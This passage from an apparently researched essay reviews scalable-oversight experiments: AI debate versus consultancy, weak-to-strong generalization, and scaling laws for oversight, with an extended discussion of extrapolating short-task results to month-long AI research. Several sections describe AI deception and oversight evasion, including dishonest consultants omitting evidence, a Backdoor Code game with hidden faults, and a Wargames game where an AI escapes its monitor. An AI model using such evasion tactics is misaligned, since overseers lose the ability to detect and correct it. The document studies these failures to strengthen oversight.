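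Irving replied with an analogy to physics. Newtonian mechanics is wrong at high speeds, but physicists knew the range over which they had tested it and saw signs of its limits long before relativity and quantum theory replaced it. An AI might know the better theory while its judges know only the older one. Debaters could still convince the judges that a question lies outside the range where the older theory is reliable, and the system would then decline to answer. This limits what people can use the AI for, and Irving acknowledged that it would be fatal if, for example, competition between AIs made the better theory necessary.

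Dai was not persuaded. He argued that people can see that their philosophical theories go wrong on some questions, but can't formally define where the theories are right. He also thought philosophy was path-dependent, in that people who have accepted a wrong argument are hard to talk out of it.

Shlegeris's view seems right for a month of ordinary research, because other researchers could in principle repeat the work. It is much less reassuring about reasoning that no person could produce. Irving's analogy helps with such reasoning only if judges can tell when an argument is beyond their ability to judge. Five-minute reading experiments don't test this, because every question has a right answer.

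### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in medicine and economics, where researchers test a drug on animals or a policy in one town and want to know what it will do elsewhere. They extrapolate because the target is hard to study directly. To justify extrapolating, researchers have to show that the source and the target are alike in the ways that matter. That seems to require detailed knowledge of the target, and someone who had that knowledge could answer the question without the source experiment. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) calls this the extrapolator's circle.

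For oversight, this extrapolation is circular. To show that a result about stories also holds for month-long research, one would have to know how judges perform on month-long research, which would make the story experiments unnecessary.

Steel uses the term "simple induction" for the rule of assuming that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott observes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they are unaware of any differences. Anyone who accepts scale invariance because nobody has refuted it is relying on the same rule.

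Steel replies that researchers don't need to know everything about the target. In his method, comparative process tracing, they first work out the chain of causes in the source. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every earlier effect has to pass through.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but, as far as researchers found, not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers instead compared how each species breaks the poison down. Mice were extremely effective at detoxifying it in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans were not. The poison also produced the same kind of DNA mutation in living rats and in human cells in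 the laboratory. The researchers therefore concluded that the rat was the better guide to the effect in people, without having traced the whole process in people.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that the method works less well for predictions. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers in people who had already been exposed. Planning to hand out free bed nets against malaria is harder, because people in the new place might use them as fishing nets, and planners can't learn this from local statistics before the nets arrive. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process, such as whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net.

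Relying on debate to check a month of AI research requires a prediction of this harder kind, since no leading company is known to do it yet. But researchers could test parts of the process. In the reading experiments, most of the benefit depended on one late step, in which the judge compared a piece of evidence with a claim. Even without knowing the right answer to a month-long task, an experimenter can record whether the AI directs reviewers to a specific piece of evidence, whether they open it, and whether they can tell if it supports the claim. If reviewers of long work rarely reach that step, the result from the reading experiments doesn't carry over.

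Even if they do get that far, the inference is incomplete. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's theorem requires that the different causal paths in the source don't push in opposite directions. An AI adviser violates this requirement because it can both inform and mislead the same judge. The theorem also supports only the conclusion that the cause has a positive effect in the target. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, notes that predicting the size of an effect requires stronger assumptions, and more evidence for them, than predicting that there will be an effect. All three forms of scale invariance are claims about size. Francesco Guala, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best analysis so far but thinks that some extrapolations may succeed without tracing any process.

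Acting on a result can also change the system that produced it. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Villagers were better off at first, but the short time between crops led landowners to rent combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, and the poorest villagers' wages suffered. Training an AI on its judges' verdicts also changes the system, because it rewards whatever persuades those judges. Accuracy measured before the training may therefore not hold after it.

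Khosrowi (2021) also argues that the circle is a matter of degree, and suggests asking how much the conclusion would change if the source experiment had come out differently. A developer who has checked hundreds of month-long results against known outcomes would probably make the same decision whether the reading experiment had found 77% or 50%, so the reading experiment adds almost nothing. A developer with no month-long results has to rely entirely on the reading experiment and an untested form of scale invariance. A few dozen checked results at a range of lengths could show which form of scale invariance fits best, while still leaving the short experiments some influence on the decision.

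## Finding out why the judges in the short experiments were accurate

Steel's method begins with the chain of causes in the source experiment, so applying an accuracy of 84% to months of work requires knowing what made the judges accurate. The debaters' arguments may have informed them, or someone may have shown them the passage that settled the question. They may have already known the answer, or the AI arguing for the wrong answer may have lied badly. Judges who relied on a decisive passage could also do well on a longer text that contains one, but judges who benefited from bad lying will do worse as AI improves.

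### Extracts helped and arguments did not

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues looked twice for a benefit from debate-style arguments and found none. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

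The judges were 194 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story open. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had the extracts for both answers, and could click on an extract to jump to its place in the text. In the third they had the arguments as well. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not help.

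Parrish and colleagues then surveyed 91 of the judges. Those who said they read the extracts were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't, but whether they read the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

The time limit seems to have had little effect on accuracy. In pilot tests, judges given 60, 90 or 120 seconds performed almost identically, or slightly worse at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, the median judge finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the condition, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate.

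For a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, a 60-second limit gives a time ratio of 15 to 30, and a 120-second limit gives half that. If the ratio determined accuracy in this range, doubling the limit should have helped. But most judges stopped after about a minute anyway, so the longer limit probably added little to the time they used. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a right answer, which may have encouraged them to move on. A ratio calculated from the limit therefore understates the real gap. The same could happen with a reviewer who has an afternoon to review a month's work and decides in the first hour.

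Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that judges needed rebuttals, because the existing arguments did not respond to each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they hired ten writers to rebut those arguments. They also tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the 16 who did best, and allowed them up to five minutes per judgement. They based this limit on the pilot, in which three quarters of these judges finished with the first arguments within 101 seconds and with the story within 195, a total of just under five minutes.

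Judges who had the story and the extracts but no arguments answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With arguments, they got 72.8% right and 20.4% wrong. With counter-arguments as well, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. None of these differences was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues then changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more often and made fewer mistakes, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

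One explanation for this result is that the judges didn't need the arguments, because they could open the story and the extracts showed them where to look. Leaving out abstentions, judges without arguments were right 81% of the time, not far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues later measured for judges who read whole debates. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions under different rules, but it suggests that well-chosen quotations account for much of judges' accuracy in debates. Poor writing seems a less likely explanation, because when the researchers rated a sample of the arguments themselves, the average was above 7 out of 10, and the arguments for right answers scored higher than those for wrong ones.

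### What an opponent adds

The judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues had no access to the story. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge explains almost none of the judges' accuracy.

The amount of evidence judges saw can't explain why they were more accurate in debates (84%) than in consultancies. They saw less of the story in debates, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

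Who chooses the evidence seems to matter more. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. A consultant could do this by quoting real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leaving out those that contradicted it. The judge could ask questions but had to guess what was missing. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and gains by quoting the missing passage.

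Having an opponent also makes claims without quotations more credible. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to rely on quotations because nobody could contradict them, whereas a debater's claim gains weight if the other side fails to refute it. This lets a judge decide on little evidence, but the opponent's silence is informative only if the opponent would have found any flaw in the claim.

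The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancies about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. They partially checked for effects of this change, but a study that assigned everyone at random from the start would be better evidence.

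The judges' accuracy varied a great deal. The two best judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this variation is luck, because each person judged few debates, but the average of 84% may not describe any particular judge.

Michael and colleagues also classified the mistakes, about 25 in each format. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The scoring rule included a small penalty for each extra round, which may have encouraged judges to stop early. Most of these mistakes look avoidable, so more skilled debaters and more patient judges might do better on the same task.

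With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 lying badly, or got it to make a good case for the other side, and concluded that it was defending a falsehood. They had no such clue when it argued for the right answer. This helps explain why consultancy with GPT-4 did as well as debate, and it means that part of the 80% accuracy in those consultancies came from GPT-4 being bad at lying.

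### More persuasive debaters

If skilled human debaters helped judges more than GPT-4 did, better AI debaters might help more too. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same kind of question and again hiding the story from the judge. They limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words so that neither format could do better by showing judges more text. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

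To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 drafts of each argument, and a second model, which played the judge and hadn't seen the story, picked the draft it found most convincing. In some versions, a model also criticised the drafts and the debater revised them. None of these steps rewarded truth. The researchers then held a tournament between 20 such debaters and gave each an Elo rating, a skill score calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

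Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Judges' accuracy therefore rose with the debaters' rating when a debater argued against a copy of itself. With consultants, judges' accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so dishonest consultants have more room to improve and gain the most from picking the best of many drafts.

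Debate may have differed partly because of how the debaters persuaded judges. Stronger debaters used more and longer real quotations from the story, while weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. As long as quoting the story is the best way to win, a debater who tries harder to win gives the judge better evidence.

Most of the evidence for this trend comes from AI judges, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues made a rougher comparison with human judges, who were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, although one was rated 139 points above the other, enough to win about 69% of their debates. People and AI judges evidently find different things persuasive. Picking the best of 16 drafts, as the strongest debater did, is also much milder pressure than training a model on thousands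 of human verdicts. Even if accuracy rose over the range in the experiment, it could fall once debaters learn to exploit their judges' weaknesses.

Human judges also reported how confident they were, and after debates they tended to be underconfident. When the researchers discarded every answer with a confidence below 75%, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. Filtering by confidence would be useful at a larger gap between people and AI, because a reviewer could act on the confident judgements and send the rest for a longer check. Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were less well calibrated at high confidence, and those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that confidence did not track accuracy among people judging deliberately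 manipulated debates.

Pooling the votes of up to six judges per question, weighted by confidence, also raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' mistakes, since different judges often read different debates on the same question. The gain will shrink at a larger gap between people and AI if judges start making the same mistakes, because pooling corrects only independent errors.

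### The verified quotations

Judges without the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so Khan and colleagues used a program to check the debaters' quotations. Debaters marked each passage they quoted, and the program searched the story for those exact words, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It labelled the quotation verified if it found them and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could still quote a passage out of context, but they could no longer pass off an invented one as genuine.

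To find out how much this mattered, they tested arguments and quotes separately and together, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The pattern was the same for consultants. Letting them write any free prose made it easier to defend the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their human experiments anyway, because people find debates easier to read with them.

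Nobody repeated this comparison with human judges, but other evidence suggests the same conclusion. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues had already found that extracts, but not arguments, helped human judges. Access to genuine, relevant quotations is the best-supported of the possible causes of accuracy, because two groups of researchers found it with different judges and different designs.

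The judges' mistakes show the limits of quotations. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer, and often found several causes. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and often the story contained a much better one. In 26%, the right answer was hard to support with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences from the text. Stronger debaters could choose better quotations, but that wouldn't help when the story has no decisive passage to quote.

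The researchers accepted that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the tool, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expected other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as data in a debate about physics. They also pointed out that a model may know things from its training that it can't cite. They had no evidence about questions that draw on much more material than one story.

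### When the judge can see everything

Side by side, the four studies suggest that debate helps judges who can't read the source.

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Yes, for 90 seconds | Best with extracts | No gain from adding arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Yes, for up to five minutes | 75% | 72% |
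| Michael and colleagues | None | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | 60% (no help), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

The studies also differ in other ways. In the first two, the writers worked separately and never responded to a judge, and the judges read at most two rounds. But an appendix by Khan and colleagues supports the same interpretation. Before they turned to stories, they tried debate on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, with GPT-4 debating and a weaker model, Anthropic's older Claude 2, judging. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than when it answered directly.

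They also had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten collections of questions. It did worse than when it answered alone on every collection except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the specialist science questions in GPQA, which GPT-4 usually got wrong, it seemed to them that the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case for the right answer.

Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. AI debaters also often gave up when they had to defend a false answer. A debater arguing about a story can find real quotations that make a wrong answer look plausible, but a wrong answer to a maths question is much harder to defend. Models with honesty training also tended to concede or point out their own errors. When the debater for the wrong answer concedes, the judge easily gets the question right, but the result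 doesn't show whether debate works against a model determined to deceive.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the result. The experiment assumed that AIs and judges were equally clever and differed only in what they had read, which may not be true of future systems. As he understood it, debate had also failed on other tasks, so he thought readers should treat the paper as finding a case where debate works. Success on an interesting task picked in advance would have been stronger evidence. He suggested physics questions as a more natural test, with a notably weaker model as judge and the judge's own unaided answer as the baseline.

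A co-author agreed that the abstract needed more caveats and that debate needed testing in other fields. The published abstract limits the finding to the QuALITY task. The co-author didn't consider the failures strong evidence against debate, since the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks and hadn't trained any models to debate. Judges weaker than GPT-4 had also been nearly useless. Even on the stories, debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave no clear benefit to GPT-3.5. Greenblatt had similarly argued that one model of the day was too weak to judge and the others were too close to the debaters in ability for an experiment to measure much.

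In the reply, the co-author also said they would think less of debate if GPT-4 gained nothing from judging GPT-5 debaters on tasks where GPT-5 was much better and nothing was hidden from the judge. Greenblatt's criticism holds for the question of months of work. The 88% accuracy shows only that debate can make up for a judge's missing information, because Khan and colleagues had no success when the judge lacked only ability.

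### What the judges already knew

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both the reading and the exam questions. The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that the two gains had different causes.

On the exam questions, participants did worse the longer they talked to the assistant. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This fits with people answering at once when they knew the answer, and otherwise questioning the assistant for a while and then accepting what it told them. But hard questions would lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people used, so this isn't proof. On the reading questions, conversation length made no difference.

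Suppose participants know the answers to a share k of the questions, realise when they do, and accept the model's answers to the rest. If the model gets a share m of the questions right, and is equally accurate on the questions participants know and those they don't, participants would score k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) more than the model alone.

In its best setting, the model scored 65.6% on the exam questions, and participants using it scored 75.4%. A k of about 28% would produce that whole gain even if no one spotted an error in the model's reasoning. Participants scored 57.2% on their own, as they would if they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, so they probably knew enough to account for the gain.

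The gain shrinks as the model improves, because k(1 − m) approaches zero as m approaches 1. With the same k, participants would add about 1.4 points if the model got 95% of the questions right. But k would probably be lower, since the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly ones that non-experts can't answer either, and it would be zero on work that no person could do.

*Confirmation bias* then reports two studies with questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language with a strict grammar), subjects that participants were unlikely to know anything useful about. Each question had two possible answers, and the model got 75% of them right. In the first study, 192 people spent about seven minutes per question talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave.

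Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before they started. This made no significant difference overall, but these people were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It does fit Michael and colleagues' finding that hearing both sides helps judges most when they would otherwise hear only an argument for the wrong answer.

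In the second study, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half of them also had a list, written by the model, of things to look up. Those with a list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without one. A list could waste their time, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Wrong answers contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem more credible. Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in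 the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held the others back, but the result is a reason not to assume that longer reviews make judges more accurate. Someone who reads a report's conclusion and then spends a week checking it may find many facts that agree with the conclusion and become more confident in it even if it is wrong.

### Which causes would survive a larger gap

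Checking quotations by computer would still work on much longer texts, since a program can search a million words for a sentence almost as quickly as five thousand. But a verified quotation from an AI's research log is weaker evidence than one from a work of fiction. In fiction the text settles what happened. The log contains only what the AI recorded, so a verified quotation proves that the AI wrote those words, not that the experiment came out that way. To get the same assurance, someone would have to check the log against something the AI doesn't control, for example by rerunning the experiment, which may take days.

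An opponent would probably help the judge at larger gaps too, and might help more. A dishonest consultant can leave a few awkward passages out of an account of a short story, but can leave whole failed experiments out of a summary of a month's work, and the judge would have even less idea what to ask for. Debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy could therefore grow even as accuracy falls in both. But the opponent still has to find the omitted evidence. The AI debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment often missed the best quotation in a text they had in full, and a month's record might be 200 times as long. The evidence also has to be short enough for the judge to assess, which it won't be if a conclusion is wrong because of how twenty separate results fit together.

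Accuracy might or might not keep rising as debaters become more persuasive. In the experiments, persuasive debaters won by quoting the story, and any judge could understand the quotations. A judge who can't follow the evidence may instead respond to a confident tone or technical vocabulary, which would give a debater trying to win a reason to use them.

The judges' own knowledge and the models' clumsy lying are unlikely to keep helping judges as AI improves. Both depend on the AI being weaker than its supervisors at something that matters, and models have improved a great deal since 2023. Khan and colleagues said that they had tested models that tended to be honest, and didn't know whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

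Judges' attention would also suffer. A 900-word transcript takes only a few minutes to read, yet inattention contributed to 25% of the mistakes Khan and colleagues found after debates. Their judges had also passed a test phase, in which nine of the original 30 dropped out. A company that needs thousands of reviews can't be as selective.

Finally, the researchers chose questions that suited the method. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous, and they offered judges two answers, one of which was always right. This made the results easier to interpret and guaranteed that the debater with the right answer had a good case. Nobody can filter a month of research this way, because several people would each have to do the month's work and reach the same conclusion.

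## Checking how accuracy changes as the judge falls further behind

Testing the curve form of scale invariance requires measuring accuracy at several gap sizes. The reading experiments offer only one or two sizes each, and their judges lacked information rather than skill. Researchers who wanted to vary the skill gap have mostly replaced the human judge with an AI model. They can then widen the gap by pairing judges and advisers of different strengths, and repeat the test thousands of times cheaply. This leaves open whether people would judge as these models do.

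### Harder answers and better critics

As an AI improves, its mistakes become harder for the person checking its work to find, but it also becomes better at finding mistakes. Whether oversight with AI help gets easier depends on which change is faster.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned language models to write critiques and asked human labellers whether each critique was clearly helpful. The labellers rated larger models' critiques as more helpful, even when each model criticised its own answers, although larger models write answers that are harder to criticise. Larger models could also use the critiques to improve their answers. To check that the critiques caused the improvement, the researchers compared these revisions with ones made without a critique.

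The best model was still substantially less helpful than people who wrote critiques. The labellers also rated single critiques, and a critique can point out a real but minor flaw and miss a serious one. The critics kept ahead of the answers over the range of models the researchers had in 2022, but that gives little reason to expect them to stay ahead as flaws become subtler.

### How much a weak supervisor can teach

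In a different kind of experiment, the weak party labels examples and the strong one learns from the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models from the GPT-4 family on a task, had them label new examples with whatever mistakes they made, and trained larger models on those labels. The largest model had used about ten million times as much computing power in its original training as the smallest. They then measured how much of the strong model's ability survived the bad labels:

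share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a step in RLHF. With a given supervisor, the share recovered on language tasks rose as the student got larger, and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the share fell as the student got larger. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On the preference task, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between the models was small.

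The curve rose on the language tasks and fell on chess, so measuring only one of them would have missed the opposite trend in the other. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) applied the same measure to image recognition, where the share fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further below the student's ceiling of 74%.

Whether the share recovered rises or falls as the gap widens also depends on which party the experimenter changes. On the language tasks, widening the gap by enlarging the student raised the share recovered, but widening it by shrinking the supervisor lowered it. People will stay roughly as able as they are while AI improves, so the relevant experiments are those that fix the supervisor and strengthen the student. The language and chess results differed in those experiments.

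The share of the gap that the student recovers can stay the same while the student falls further below its ceiling. For example, recovering half the gap leaves it 5 points below when the gap is 10 points and 20 points below when the gap is 40 points.

The curves also depended on the training method. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though for smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. On chess, they got better results by using a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

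Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup may be too easy. The strong models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of people doing these tasks well, so the labels only had to draw that ability out. A superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to draw out. Such a model might also imitate its human supervisors, mistakes included, more easily than the strong models imitated a small one.

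### Weak judges on nine kinds of task

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave judges 128 questions from each of nine collections, with two possible answers to each question. In three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were, roughly from weakest to strongest, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

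Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. A judge answering the question without help is a harder baseline to beat. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma did better with a debate than alone, but all of them did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the effect of debate didn't rise or fall steadily with the gap between judge and debaters. Gemma, the judge furthest behind the debaters, did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better with one, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggested that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

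If they are right, the benefit of debate rises and then falls as the gap widens. Extrapolating from the middle judges to weaker ones would then predict a gain where Gemma had a loss. But only one of the four judges gained significantly (p = 0.037), so the evidence for a peak is thin too.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters while keeping the strongest judge. When the article was hidden, the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters, in line with the trend Khan and colleagues found for persuasive debaters on stories. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy barely differed between debaters. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the earlier trend may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

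A reanalysis of the same transcripts examined what happens when the AI argues for the answer it believes. The AI chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the other text questions. When it chose wrongly, judges who heard only the AI usually accepted the error, while judges who also heard an opponent caught it much more often. But the opponent also made judges doubt right answers. On the questions with a hidden article, where the AI was usually right, judges who heard only the AI were more accurate overall. Average accuracy can therefore favour the method that catches fewer errors, and the more often the AI is right, the less missed errors lower the average.

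### Fitting a curve and continuing it

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted curves across the skill gap and used them to make predictions. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Up to 14 language models played both roles against one another in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
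- In Debate, the Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and another model narrates what happens.

The researchers used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play, as toddlers are at chess, and its game rating is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its game rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, more general ability no longer helps, as with two perfect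 players of noughts and crosses, and the game rating is flat again.

They tested the idea on a counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings showed all three stages. For the oversight games, they fitted a straight line, a line with a plateau at the lower end, a line with a plateau at the upper end, and a line with both plateaus. They chose among the four using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit but penalises each extra parameter.

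The slopes differed between games. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved much faster than the Guards. A forecast based only on Debate would have oversight getting easier as all models improve, while one based only on Backdoor Code would have it getting harder.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and checks the next, and so on up to the system that people want to oversee. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each check.

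This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how to read such a curve. Suppose that a Guard's rating in the game equals its general rating, and that a Houdini's is 300 points below its own general rating because hiding is hard. The target system is 400 points more capable than the Guard, so it plays the game 100 points above the Guard. By the Elo formula, the Guard wins 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)) of the time, or 36%. Adding a model halfway between them gives two checks, each across a gap of 200 points. In each, the Guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both checks succeed 41% of the time. With three checks the figure drops to 38% because there are more chances to fail, so two checks are best in this example.

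Engels and colleagues used the real lines and the best number of checks for each game to predict the following success rates at a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The predicted rates were even lower for stronger systems. A debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other three games. So although the curve predicts a much higher rate for debate than for the other games at a 400-point gap, that rate is barely better than chance.

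These figures also extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377. Even if the weakest model is the first Guard, a target 400 points above it has a rating of 1,503, which is 126 points above the strongest model that played. The researchers assumed that the sloping lines continue to that point without a plateau.

The data would not show a plateau just above the measured range, so the criterion for choosing a fit would favour the simpler line. The next table uses the same made-up ratings and keeps the system 200 points more capable than its Guard throughout. It compares a line that never levels off with one where either the Guards' or the Houdinis' skill stops growing at a general rating of 1,400.

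| General rating of Guard and system | Guard's success if both lines continue | If Guards level off at 1,400 | If Houdinis level off at 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 and 1,350 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 1,600 and 1,800 | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| 2,000 and 2,200 | 64% | 5% | 99% |

Only the top row falls within the range that Engels and colleagues measured, and the three cases are identical there. They diverge soon afterwards, and the extrapolated 64% could be far too high or far too low.

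Backdoor Code gives a reason to expect a plateau. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, those by stronger models were no more likely to escape the Guard. This source of improvement runs out once nearly every program works. The Houdinis' rating would then level off unless they also became better at hiding the fault, and these data don't show whether or when that would happen.

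Engels and colleagues acknowledged other simplifications. They prompted the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and they multiplied the chances of success in separate checks as if one failure never made another more likely. But an AI that slipped past its Guard would be the Guard in the next check, so one failure could undermine all the later checks. Their fitted lines are good evidence that the effect of a skill gap depends on the task, but weak evidence for any particular success rate beyond the strongest model tested.

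### Why a wider gap can help or hurt

*Scaling Laws* describes how oversight varies with ability but doesn't explain why debate helps some weak judges and not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines that question. The researchers hid nothing from the judge. One AI, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

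They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often a correct verdict came from checking the claims.

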